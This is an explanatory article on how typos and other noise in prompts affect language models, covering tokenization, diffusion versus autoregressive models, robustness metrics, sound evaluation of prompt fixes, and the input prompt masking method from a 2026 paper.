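# Masking and patching noisy prompts for language models: how the methods work and why surface-level fixes may fail

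## What is a noisy prompt, and what can be done to it before the model answers?

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model. A noisy prompt contains mistakes such as typos, scanning errors, stray symbols or missing words, but the request behind it is unchanged. For example, the user who typed "Whay is the capiral of France?" twice hit a key next to the t, but an English reader can still easily answer "Paris".

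A current language model will most likely get this one right too. Over many questions, though, errors like these lower accuracy. The obvious remedy is to edit the text before the model starts to answer, which is called *prompt patching*. *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise* (Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran, 2026) tested five versions of one such edit on diffusion language models, a newer family that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. None was reliably better than leaving the errors in. Understanding that result requires knowing what a typo turns into before it reaches the model and what the model does with it.

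### From letters to tokens

For most language models, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed list (the vocabulary), and replaces each token with its number on the list. The model looks up a vector for each number, and those vectors are its only input. The most widely used way to build the list, byte-pair encoding, starts with single symbols and repeatedly merges the adjacent pair that appears most often in a large body of text, until the list is full. Frequent words therefore get their own tokens, while the tokenizer splits rare strings into fragments.

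The typo "capiral" is much rarer than "capital", so a tokenizer might split it into "cap" and "iral", though the exact split varies between tokenizers. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares 14 tokenizers and reports that most of them split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all". *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives another example, in which "young" is one token but the typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". The typo adds only one letter, but the two spellings share no tokens, and one of the new tokens, "you", is a pronoun.

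How a word is split into tokens depends on how often a string occurs in the text used to build the vocabulary, not on whether it is correct. If "teh" is very common there, it may well get a token of its own. Capital letters, leading spaces and inflections also change the split, and *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) points out that any model has to learn that all the resulting sequences stand for the same word. The paper suggests that models can learn this from enough data, but not efficiently.

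In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) took words that normally have one token in Llama2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model, and broke them up in two ways. In one version they split a correctly spelt word at random ("cats" into "ca" and "ts"), and in the other they introduced a typo by swapping, dropping or adding a letter. At each layer they checked whether the internal vector for the last fragment was closest to the vector of the original, whole word. For correctly spelt words, it was in more than 80% of cases at the best layer; for misspelt words, the figure was about 40%.

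So the model repairs a good deal on its own before anyone patches the prompt. The comparison also suggests that fragmentation is only part of the damage, because the model can mostly recover a split word as long as the letters are right. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) similarly found that models are more sensitive to changes in characters than to changes in how a word is split. Splitting can still hurt performance, however. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on inputs in which no word is split, although that is a correlation, and inputs with split words also tend to contain rarer words.

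Some typos don't split a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues changed "week" to "weak" in "The number of days in a week is", and 6 of their 14 models, which differ only in their tokenizers, answered incorrectly. Both words are single tokens, and a spell-checker that looks for strings missing from a dictionary wouldn't flag "weak".

The evidence on lookalike letters is less clear. A Cyrillic "а" in "capital" looks like a Latin "a" to a human reader but is a different character to the computer. Yadav and colleagues write that modern tokenizers automatically map such letters to their Latin equivalents. That is hard to reconcile with *TokSuite*, where the models with the Llama-3.2 and Qwen-3 tokenizers lost 12% and 11% of their accuracy on prompts with lookalikes. The English part of that test has only 40 base questions, so the individual figures are rough, but a tokenizer that undid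 the substitution should have produced no loss.

### What a model does with the prompt

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right. Formally, the model assigns a text $x$ of $L$ tokens the probability

$$p(x) = p(x^1)\prod_{i=2}^{L} p(x^i \mid x^1, \dots, x^{i-1}),$$

so that each token depends on the tokens before it and on nothing after it. To answer a question, the model takes the prompt as the beginning of the text and continues it. It picks a first token for the answer, appends it, picks the next one given everything so far, and goes on until it produces a stop token. It never goes back. When it processes "capiral" it has not yet reached "of France", which would have been the best clue to the intended word, though by the time it starts on the answer the whole question is available.

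A masked diffusion language model works differently. The best-known open one is LLaDA, which Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Large Language Diffusion Models*. In training, the procedure draws a random share $t$ between 0 and 1, replaces each token of a clean text $x_0$ by a special mask token with probability $t$, and has the model predict the originals from what is left, $x_t$. The quantity that training drives down is

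$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[x_t^i = \mathrm{M}]\,\log p(x_0^i \mid x_t)\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 where position $i$ holds the mask M and 0 elsewhere, so only masked positions count. The model uses the text on both sides of each gap to make its predictions.

To answer the question about France, LLaDA starts with the prompt followed by a run of masks whose length the user sets in advance. At every step, the model receives the prompt and the unfinished answer and predicts all the missing tokens at once. The sampler keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the others again. "Paris" might appear early, with the words around it filled in later. In the tests by Yadav and colleagues, LLaDA took 128 steps and filled in the answer in blocks of 32 tokens.

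The masks cover only the answer, so the model does not correct typos in the question, even though its whole training consists of restoring damaged text. A prompt such as "Whay is the capiral of France?" stays the same from the first step to the last, and the model conditions on the misspelled words. Yadav and colleagues stress this as their reason for trying to repair the prompt separately.

The training objective creates a further problem. Masks mark the positions the model must fill, and the loss is computed only at those positions. The visible tokens are correct, apart from any typos already in the training text. A typo in a prompt is also a visible token, and nothing in the formula above trains the model to detect errors in visible tokens. A model that fills masks well may therefore still fail to identify "capiral" as a word that should be masked.

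Newer designs relax some of these limits, but so far they still leave the prompt unchanged. LLaDA's fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs left the questions unmasked. Its successor iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026), masks both during fine-tuning, but when it generates, it still appends a block of masks after the prompt and works inside that block. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) explains that plain masked diffusion cannot revise even its own output once it has revealed a token. Samplers can get around this by masking some revealed tokens again. Uniform-state diffusion, which Google's Gemma Diffusion uses, instead corrupts the training text with random tokens from the vocabulary, so the model learns to overwrite visible tokens that look wrong. That is much closer to correcting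 typos, but the model overwrites tokens in the block of the answer it is generating, not in the prompt.

### Kinds of noise

Yadav and colleagues sort noise into five types that act on characters and four that act on words. Applied to the question about France, they look roughly like this:

| Level | Type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Character | Transposition | What is the captial of France? |
| Character | Deletion | What is the captal of France? |
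| Character | Insertion | What is the capiptal of France? |
| Character | Neighbouring key | Whay is the capiral of France? |
| Character | Lookalike letter | What is the capital of France? (with a Cyrillic "а") |
| Word | Deletion | What is the of France? |
| Word | Local shuffling | What the is capital of France? |
| Word | Synonym | What is the metropolis of France? |
| Word | Repetition | What is the capital capital of France? |

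They apply the character types at rates of 5, 10, 20 and 30% and the word types at 10, 20 and 30%, which makes 32 conditions for each set of questions.

Some of the nine types are easier to repair than others. The first four rows contain errors that a spelling corrector can try to fix. The synonym row contains no error, though the synonym may shift the meaning slightly. With "capital" deleted, the question could be about the president of France or the population, and no edit can recover what the user wanted. This prompt counts as noisy only because the experimenter knows the original request.

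Other researchers define noise differently. *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups spelling and grammatical errors with ambiguity and language mixing as "general noise", and treats very long prompts and deliberate attacks separately. Irrelevant text and edits that change the request are both easy to confuse with noise. In "My sister plays the accordion. What is the capital of France?" every word is correct, but the model has to ignore the first sentence, which is a different skill from reading through a misspelling. If an edit replaces "France" with "Greece", the right answer changes, and a model that still answered "Paris" would be stable but wrong.

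That last boundary is not always clear. "Iran" and "Iraq" differ by one letter, so a typo can turn a question about one country into a valid question about the other, and nothing in the text shows whether the user made a mistake.

### Kinds of remedy

Most proposals edit the prompt, and they differ in how much of it they change. Input prompt masking, the method that Yadav and colleagues tested, flags tokens that look corrupt, replaces them with masks and lets a diffusion model fill them in before it answers. This suits the model because it was trained to fill in masked text. But masking "capiral" discards six correct letters out of seven and leaves "What is the … of France?", which has many good completions.

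Rewriting passes the whole prompt through a model that corrects the errors. *Spelling Correction with Denoising Transformer* (2021), an early example, generated realistic typos in search queries and trained a model to recover the originals. With about one typo per query, the model learned to copy its input by default and make changes only where its confidence was fairly high. A rewriter can use the surviving letters of "capiral" as well as the words around it to recover "capital", but it can also change text that was already correct.

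A voting scheme avoids relying on a single repair. It masks different words in several copies of the prompt, has the model answer each copy, and returns the most common answer. If a misspelt word is causing the error, the model should answer correctly on the copies that mask it, and with luck those copies outnumber the rest. The model has to answer every copy, so the computation grows with the number of copies.

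Re-encoding changes how the computer represents the text but not its wording, so that clean and noisy forms come out more alike. The tokenizer of XGLM, a multilingual model, applies a standard Unicode normalisation that turns decorative characters into plain ones. In experiments by Altıntaş and colleagues, the model with this tokenizer lost 11% of its accuracy on decorative text, compared with an average loss of 53% across all 14 models. However, such a tokenizer can't represent decorative text when a user wants it. A more radical option is to drop the learned vocabulary and feed the model raw bytes, as ByT5 does. A wrong letter then alters a byte or two instead of changing how the word is split into tokens, but the model has to train on bytes from the start, so this is hardly a patch for an existing model.

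The remaining option is to leave the prompt as it is and change the model. Zhang and colleagues describe one method, TaiChi, that uses contrastive learning to push the model towards similar outputs for an original input and its perturbed version. If that works, "capiral" needs no correction, because the model gives the same answer with or without the typo.

Interpretability researchers use "patching" in a different sense. In *activation patching*, they copy an internal vector from one run of a model into another to find out what that vector contributes to the output. In a closely related experiment, Kaplan and colleagues asked Llama2-7B to repeat a word twice, but replaced the word in the prompt with the vector the model had computed for the word's last fragment in an earlier run. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. Activation patching helps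 locate where in a model something happens, but it doesn't clean the prompt. Yadav and colleagues suggest it as future work for finding where the handling of noisy prompts fails.

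## How much does noise cost, and what must a fix beat?

When noise lowers a model's accuracy from 60% to 50%, the model loses ten percentage points, or a sixth of the accuracy it had. Yadav and colleagues report the second kind of figure. Their Robustness Degradation Index (RDI) at noise rate $r$ is

$$\mathrm{RDI}(r) = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_r}{A_{\text{clean}}},$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on clean prompts and $A_r$ the accuracy on noisy ones. It is 0 when noise costs nothing and 1 when no correct answers are left.

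On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, LLaDA-8B solved 62.5% of the clean problems and an average of 43.4% of the noisy ones across the 32 noise conditions. Its RDI is (0.625 − 0.434) / 0.625 = 0.306, so noise reduced its accuracy by almost a third.

Dividing by the clean accuracy puts strong and weak models on one scale, but it can make a weak model look better than it is. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, LLaDA has an RDI of 0.319 and Meta's LLaMA-3-8B has 0.408, so LLaDA ranks as more robust. But noise cut LLaDA's accuracy from 18.5% to 12.8%, and LLaMA-3's from 54.5% to 32.3%. LLaMA-3 is still the better choice for people who type badly, because it gets two and a half times as many noisy questions right. Yadav and colleagues advise reading the index together with the accuracy.

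RDI can also be negative, because a model sometimes does slightly better with noise than without. Yadav and colleagues state that RDI lies between 0 and 1, and a few of their averages are slightly higher than their accuracies imply. For example, accuracies of 18.5% and 12.8% give 0.308, but the paper reports 0.319. Counting negative values as zero would explain this, though the paper doesn't mention it.

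A second score in the paper has a bigger problem. For each type of noise, Yadav and colleagues add up $\mathrm{RDI}(r)\cdot\Delta r$ over the noise rates to get the area under the curve. RDI is at most 1 and the rates stop at 0.30, so the area can't exceed 0.30, but the printed scores go up to 0.766. They probably divided by the width of the range, which would give an average RDI, but they don't mention this step. The scores can still rank the noise types if the same step applies to all of them. In that ranking, lookalike letters are the mildest character noise for LLaDA on both tasks listed (0.129 on GSM8K, against 0.580 for deleted letters), yet Yadav and colleagues describe them as the most damaging.

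### Diffusion models against autoregressive ones

Diffusion models use context from both directions, so they might cope better with noise than autoregressive models. To test this, Yadav and colleagues compared two diffusion models with autoregressive models of about the same size: LLaDA-8B with LLaMA-3-8B, and Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B. Each model answered 200 questions per noise condition, and the results are averages over three random seeds. The third task, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy on clean prompts, mean accuracy on noisy prompts, and the RDI in brackets.

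| Task | LLaDA | LLaMA-3 | Dream | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.5 → 12.8 (0.319) | 54.5 → 32.3 (0.408) | 22.0 → 14.4 (0.345) | 40.0 → 26.7 (0.333) |
| GSM8K | 62.5 → 43.4 (0.306) | 46.0 → 24.5 (0.470) | 19.0 → 12.1 (0.374) | 82.5 → 56.8 (0.315) |
| ARC-Challenge | 86.0 → 64.3 (0.252) | 84.0 → 54.2 (0.354) | 81.5 → 64.9 (0.204) | 90.0 → 72.0 (0.200) |

The diffusion model LLaDA lost a smaller share of its accuracy than LLaMA-3 in about nine out of ten conditions. Dream, also a diffusion model, did better than Qwen2.5 in fewer than half, and it did significantly worse on GSM8K. If diffusion alone made a model robust, both should have done better than the models they were compared with. Yadav and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on a model's weights, meaning what it learned from its particular training, and not on its architecture.

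That conclusion seems right that diffusion does not guarantee robustness, but its positive claim is less well supported. The models in each pair match in size but not in training, so LLaDA's lead could come from its data, from diffusion or from both. The significance tests also treat the 32 conditions as separate observations, though 5% and 10% rates of the same noise are nearly repeats. LLaDA's lead is probably large enough to remain significant if the tests accounted for this overlap, but Dream's deficit on GSM8K (p = 0.013) might not be.

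Another reason to doubt Dream's deficit is that the noise affected the whole prompt, including the instruction to write the final number after four hash marks, so a model could solve the problem and still be marked wrong for its formatting. Yadav and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test with noise only in the question, using three noise types at a rate of 20%. LLaDA kept its lead over LLaMA-3. Dream was now slightly ahead of Qwen2.5 on GSM8K (RDI 0.383 against 0.460), though on only 50 questions per condition.

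Two models that share an architecture family give better evidence that the weights matter. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compares 41 models on sorting user requests by what the user wants. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by only 1.3 points. Its predecessor of the same size, Qwen2-7B, had the highest accuracy on clean text but lost nearly nine times as much. The test used 500 requests and a single random draw of typos, so the factor of nine is rough, but clean accuracy was clearly a poor guide to accuracy with typos.

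### What counts as a realistic typo

Most noise in these experiments comes from a program that damages letters at random. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a generator that imitates typing errors in 12 languages. It picks longer words more often, since people make more mistakes in them, and favours letters later in the word. It then replaces, inserts, deletes or swaps a letter according to the language's keyboard layout. It swaps only letters that a touch typist types with different hands. People judged 15 English sentences from MulTypo and 15 from a generator that ignored the keyboard. On average, they found 10 of MulTypo's sentences natural, compared with fewer than 5 of the other generator's. Arabic was the exception, with no advantage for MulTypo.

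Zhao and colleagues then tested 18 open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters. With typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average score, depending on family and size. In the Gemma family, the loss shrank from 9.9% for the smallest model to 3.7% for the largest, but in the Qwen family the smallest and largest both lost 5.7%. Scores fell more in maths than in judging whether one sentence follows from another. An English-only test would have missed most of the damage, because Gemma's score rose by 2% in English, which is best read as no loss, but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian.

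The choice of typo generator greatly affects scores. At a typo rate of 40%, Gemma-3-4B scored 42.7 on maths problems with MulTypo's errors, 36.2 with misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history, and 26.0 with the generator that ignores keyboards. The same typo rate can therefore do different amounts of damage, so RDI values from different studies aren't directly comparable. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models' training text already contained human-like typos.

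Altered numbers may be part of the explanation too. MulTypo never changes digits or number words, because swapping the digits of "48" changes the problem. If the cruder generator lacked that rule, some of the answers marked wrong were correct for the altered questions. Yadav and colleagues, who damaged the entire prompt, describe no such exemption. Some of the loss they measured on GSM8K may therefore be impossible to fix, because the text no longer contains the number the user meant.

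### Larger and newer models

The evidence so far comes from small models, and LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5 date from 2024. Small models also give erratic results. In *LANTERN* (2026), another test of open models, Phi-4 lost 9.79% on a reasoning benchmark under one kind of noise, while two smaller models improved slightly.

Two studies include larger commercial models. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) gave each word a 50% chance of a typo, far more than most people make, and averaged results over six multiple-choice benchmarks. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changed one letter in 10% of the words and averaged results over four benchmarks, including GSM8K. The RDI values in the table are calculated from the accuracies reported in both papers.

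| Study | Model | Clean | Noisy | RDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 74.4 | 0.05 |
| | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 64.7 | 0.13 |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 0.11 |
| Zhu and colleagues (neighbouring keys) | GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 0.10 |
| | GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 0.16 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 0.21 |

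Strong models still lose accuracy to typos, though mostly a smaller share than the 7B and 8B models tested by Yadav and colleagues. The averages are imprecise. For GPT-5, Romanou and colleagues report an average loss of 9.3 points, with a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.2. The interval is wide because the loss varies so much between the six benchmarks. GPT-5.4 is the most recent commercial model in either study, and newer ones have come out since.

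The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning at length before answering helps a model cope with typos such as "capiral". GPT-5.4 lost 14.7 points to neighbouring-key errors with reasoning switched on and 9.3 with it off. Romanou and colleagues found a small effect in the other direction. Claude Opus 4.5's loss from three kinds of word-level noise shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning step by step. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), which tests models that use tools such as search, found no close relation between reasoning ability and robustness. Its explanation is that reasoning models train on carefully cleaned data and tend to invent a story that makes the noise seem sensible. That could also explain the GPT-5.4 result, but nobody has tested it on that model.

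Studies only partly agree on whether model size and instruction tuning reduce sensitivity to noise. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 open models by changing the template around a question, for example by writing "ANSWERS" for "Answers". Larger models and instruction-tuned models reacted less. Zhao and colleagues also found some benefit from size, but instruction tuning did not protect the models they tested against typos. Robustness to one kind of surface change evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind.

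A fall in accuracy also doesn't always mean that the model misunderstood the prompt. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, word-level noise cut the score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model from 37.2% to 0.9%. Romanou and colleagues found that the models copied the noise into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so a program with correct logic could still fail to run. In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), GPT-4.1-nano began several answers with "Likely a typo", although the prompt asked for only a letter. The typos in that study lowered the three models' accuracy by different amounts, perhaps enough to change their ranking.

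### The comparisons that a fix needs

A fix has to beat the noisy baseline, the accuracy with the errors left in. That is the minimum, and a fix can clear it for reasons that have nothing to do with removing noise. A fair test gives the same model the same questions in six versions:

| Version of the prompt | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Clean | The best that noise removal alone should achieve |
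| Noisy | The baseline that the fix must beat |
| Noisy, then fixed | What the fix achieves |
| Clean, then fixed | Damage to prompts that needed no repair, or a gain unrelated to noise |
| Noisy, with the same number of random edits | The effect of editing as such |
| Noisy, with a corrector that knows the true text | Whether the loss comes from the repairs or from somewhere else |

Researchers first have to check that the noise leaves the right answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5 inspect 2,400 damaged questions, and it flagged five as having lost crucial information. In some of these, a missing "of" or "to" made a quantity ambiguous. Human annotators mostly agreed with GPT-5's judgements on a smaller sample.

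The first three versions give the *recovery share*, the part of the lost accuracy that the fix wins back:

$$\text{recovery share} = \frac{A_{\text{fixed}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If a fix raised LLaDA's accuracy on noisy GSM8K problems from 43.4% to 53%, it would recover 9.6 of the 19.1 points lost to noise, or about half. The share recovered is negative when a fix lowers accuracy further.

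The recovery share is unstable when noise lowers accuracy only slightly, because the denominator is close to zero. Noise lowered LLaDA's accuracy on TriviaQA by 5.7 points, or about 11 questions out of 200, so a single question moves the recovery share by about 9 percentage points. Zhu and colleagues had the same problem when they used this formula for changes inside the model. For one such change to a Qwen model, with 100 questions and a gap of 14 points, their 95% interval ran from −625% to −64%. The change did harm, but the interval is too wide to estimate the amount with any precision.

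Results from Romanou and colleagues suggest that it's important to test a fix on clean prompts too, a step that is easy to leave out. They had GPT-4o reword clean questions freely while keeping the meaning. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 43.5% to 46.7%, even though there was no noise to remove. If a rewriter adds three points to that model's score on noisy prompts, the entire gain might therefore come from phrasing that the model handles better. The same rewording lowered GPT-5's score from 74.0% to 69.4%, so a rewriter that helps one model can hurt another. When a fix raises the score on clean prompts, the recovery share can exceed 100%, and it's more informative to compare scores on the fixed noisy prompts with scores on the fixed clean ones.

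Whether a fix is worth using also depends on how much it lowers accuracy on clean prompts. For example, a fix that adds five points on noisy prompts and loses one point on clean ones raises overall accuracy only if more than one prompt in six is noisy. In a service where most people type carefully, a fix could beat the noisy baseline in every experiment and still lower overall accuracy.

Random edits are a control for the disruption caused by changing any tokens. If a fix changes nine tokens and accuracy falls, the fix may have chosen the wrong tokens, or any nine changes might do the same harm. Zhu and colleagues used a similar control to test whether typos lower accuracy by making prompts longer, since misspelt words are split into more tokens. They padded clean GSM8K problems with neutral words until they were as long as the misspelt ones. Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.4% on the original problems,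 66.2% with padding and 64.2% with neighbouring-key typos. The 3.2-point drop with padding was more than half of the 5.2-point drop with typos.

An *oracle test* uses a corrector that knows the true text. If it replaces every damaged word, the model receives the clean prompt, and its accuracy should return to the clean level. If it doesn't, something else in the procedure is at fault, such as a change in spacing or layout. A more limited oracle is often more useful. It might mark the damaged words and leave the fix to fill them in, or supply the true text only for the words the fix chose to change. A large gain from marking alone would mean that the fix's main problem is finding the errors.

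### Comparing the same questions in pairs

Imagine that a model gets 100 of 200 noisy questions right, and 108 right after a fix. Accuracy has gone from 50% to 54%. Two very different fixes could produce those totals:

| | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before and after | 98 | 58 |
| Wrong before, right after | 10 | 50 |
| Right before, wrong after | 2 | 42 |
| Wrong before and after | 90 | 50 |

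Fix A repaired ten answers and broke two. Fix B changed the outcome on nearly half of the questions, repairing slightly more answers than it broke. The evidence for A is much stronger, even though both fixes have the same accuracy.

McNemar's test makes use of the difference. It ignores the questions whose outcome stayed the same, since they favour neither version of the prompt. For the rest, it asks how surprising the split would be if each change were equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 turns up about 4% of the time by chance. One at least as uneven as 50 to 42 turns up almost half the time. With $b$ repaired answers and $c$ broken ones, the usual approximation is

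$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and values above 3.84 count as significant at the 5% level. Fix A gets 5.3 and Fix B gets 0.7. (For counts as small as A's, it's better to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.)

Treating the two sets of answers as coming from different questions would hide even Fix A's four-point gain, because the difference between two separate samples of 200 has a standard error of about five points here. Much of that uncertainty comes from some questions being harder than others. Pairing the answers by question removes that part, because each question is compared with itself.

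Romanou and colleagues provide a real example, though it concerns step-by-step reasoning and not a prompt fix. Of 83,870 questions, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 3,413 correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 correctly only without it. McNemar's test gives $\chi^2 \approx 788$, which rules out chance for practical purposes, but the gain is only 2.3 percentage points. The test shows only whether a difference is likely to be real, so the size of the difference needs to be reported too.

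With 200 questions, a researcher has the opposite problem and can miss a gain of several points. Suppose a fix changes the outcome on 40 of them. To pass the test, it has to repair at least 27 and break no more than 13, a gain of seven points. With 2,000 questions and the same proportion of changes, about two points would be enough. So "no significant improvement" in a study of 200 questions doesn't mean that the fix is useless. This applies to the masking experiments by Yadav and colleagues, most of which used 200 questions per condition, and to the padding control, where padding and typos differed by ten questions out of 500, or two points. Zhu and colleagues base their argument against length as the explanation on a separate analysis of 4,160 examples, in which splitting words predicted new errors even after they accounted for the change in length.

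Small studies can also produce false successes. A researcher who tries 20 settings of a useless fix can expect one of them to pass at the 5% level. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the setting on one set of questions and report its result on another. The researcher also needs to repeat the test with different random typos, because a single draw can happen to damage the words that matter most.

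### Edits that should change the answer

All these comparisons assume that the clean prompt is what the user meant, which is true by construction in a benchmark. A corrector that turned every prompt into the best-known question resembling it would score very well, because the benchmark contains the best-known questions, but it would badly fail users who wanted something unusual.

Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, tested whether models themselves behave like this. They took 50 problems from LeetCode, a site for practising programming, and edited each one in up to ten steps. One series of edits deleted more and more of the text, another reversed a decisive word, such as "max" to "min", and a third replaced ordinary words with obscure technical ones, so that "characters" might become "phonemes". Six commercial models from 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet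 4, wrote 11,853 programs in all, and the researchers ran each program against the tests for the *original* problem. Passing those tests is a success of sorts after deletions, but a failure after a reversal, because the program solves the original problem instead of the edited one.

The models still passed in 85% of cases with 90% of the prompt missing. When a single decisive word was reversed, changing the task, only 54% of the programs stopped passing the old tests, so the models often failed to respond to the change.

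The function name in the starter code explains part of this. When Ismailov and Asanova replaced it with the neutral word "solved", the median pass rate after the deletions fell to 65%. With the name in place, the models could apparently recognise a familiar exercise and write the standard solution without working out the damaged text, which looks like robustness to noise in the results. Extra reasoning didn't make the models more attentive. The reasoning versions passed the old tests about as often as the ordinary ones after reversals, and slightly more often after the obscure words.

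Both headline figures need some correction. According to the method section, each step deleted 10% of the *remaining* tokens, so ten steps would leave about 35% of the text, not 10%. Either the description or the 90% figure is wrong. The 54% probably overstates how often the models solved the new problem, because a broken program also fails the old tests, and 8 to 15% of the programs failed even when the prompt was untouched. Neither objection changes the finding that nearly half of the programs passed the old tests after a reversal.

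A prompt fix adds another opportunity for the same mistake. Suppose a user takes a well-known exercise and asks for the minimum where the usual version asks for the maximum. A model that fills in or rewrites text according to what is likely may "correct" that word, so the answering model receives "maximum" instead of what the user typed. A fair test therefore also needs prompts with deliberate changes of meaning, each with a new correct answer, and should score them with and without the fix. If the fix repairs "capiral" but also changes "minimum" to "maximum", the gain on typos must be weighed against the resulting wrong answers.

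## How does input prompt masking work, and did it help?

In input prompt masking (IPM), the diffusion model proofreads the prompt before answering it. Yadav and colleagues expand the abbreviation as "Input Prompt Masking" in their introduction and as "Input Denoising via Partial Masking" in their description of the method, but both names refer to the same procedure.

The idea comes from machine translation. In *Mask-Predict*, Ghazvininejad, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a model to translate by filling in masks. The translation starts as a row of $N$ masks, and the model fills in all of them at once. In each later round $t$ of $T$, the procedure masks the $N(T-t)/T$ words with the lowest probabilities and the model predicts them again. In one example from German, the first attempt was "The departure of the French combat completed completed on 20 November". Two rounds later it was "The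 withdrawal of French combat troops was completed on November 20th". On an English–German benchmark, the score for overlap with human translations rose from 18.1 after one round to 25.9 after four and 27.0 after ten.

Yadav and colleagues present IPM as an extension of Mask-Predict, but the two tasks differ. Mask-Predict revises the model's own draft while the German source sentence stays visible and intact, so the model can check each new guess against it. A noisy prompt has no second copy, so when IPM masks a token, it hides the only evidence of what the user typed there.

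### The procedure on a short prompt

Take "Whay is the capiral of France?" and suppose that the tokenizer cuts it into nine tokens. In the first phase, IPM makes nine copies of the prompt and masks a different token in each. For every copy, the model computes the probability of the token behind the mask. The score of token $i$ in the noisy prompt $\tilde{x}$ is

$$s_i = \log p_\theta(\tilde{x}_i \mid \tilde{x}_{\setminus i}),$$

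where $\tilde{x}_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt with only that token hidden. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) used the same calculation to judge whole sentences, by adding up the scores of their tokens.

In the second phase, IPM flags every token whose probability is below a threshold $\tau$, provided that the token has at least three characters. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they show how the rule works:

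| Token | Probability when masked | Flagged at τ = 0.10? |
|---|---|---|
| Wh | 0.70 | No |
| ay | 0.001 | No, too short |
| is | 0.97 | No |
| the | 0.94 | No |
| cap | 0.40 | No |
| iral | 0.001 | Yes |
| of | 0.98 | No |
| France | 0.06 | Yes |
| ? | 0.95 | No |

In the third phase, IPM masks all the flagged tokens together, which leaves "Whay is the cap___ of ___?". The model fills the gaps over $T_d$ steps, starting with its most confident prediction. Then it answers the repaired prompt as usual.

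Here the model will probably complete "cap" to "capital". The second gap needs a country, and the model may well choose France, a common example in questions like this. If the user had asked about Malawi, the model would be more likely to insert a different country and answer the wrong question. The typo in "Whay" remains because "ay" is too short to qualify for masking.

### How the variants choose tokens

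Yadav and colleagues tried several rules for choosing which tokens to mask:

| Variant | Tokens it masks | Settings with published results |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | All tokens with a probability below τ | τ = 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 |
| TopK | The K tokens with the lowest scores | K = 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 |
| Uniform | A fixed share ρ of the tokens, regardless of score | ρ = 0.10 |
| Iterative | As above, in up to three rounds | Three rounds |
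| EditDistance | Words close in spelling to a dictionary word | One |
| Hybrid | Tokens that a spell-checker doesn't recognise | One |

The paper gives full pseudocode only for Threshold and a short description of Hybrid. The other rules in the table are inferences from the variants' names and parameters. The paper doesn't state whether EditDistance masks the suspect word or replaces it with the nearest dictionary word. If it replaces the word, it's an ordinary spelling corrector and the diffusion model plays no part in the repair.

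The paper is inconsistent about what was tested. It refers to five variants throughout, but reports results for the six families above. It lists K values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 and τ values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, which only partly match the settings in the published results. It also lists three values of ρ but reports results for only one.

The number of refilling steps $T_d$ is 64 in the main text and 16 in the appendix. The difference affects the amount of compute needed but probably has little effect on accuracy. If the model has two gaps to fill, 16 steps are more than enough to fill them one at a time.

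To score a prompt of $L$ tokens, the model has to process $L$ masked copies. Yadav and colleagues process 16 copies at a time, so the two added phases take about

$$\frac{L}{16} + T_d$$

passes through the model. With 64 tokens and $T_d = 16$, that is 4 + 16 = 20 passes on top of the 128 that LLaDA uses to generate an answer. With $T_d = 64$ it is 68. Yadav and colleagues estimate that the cheaper version takes about 1.5 times as long as normal generation. The pass count alone would give 1.16, but a pass over 16 copies takes longer than a pass over one.

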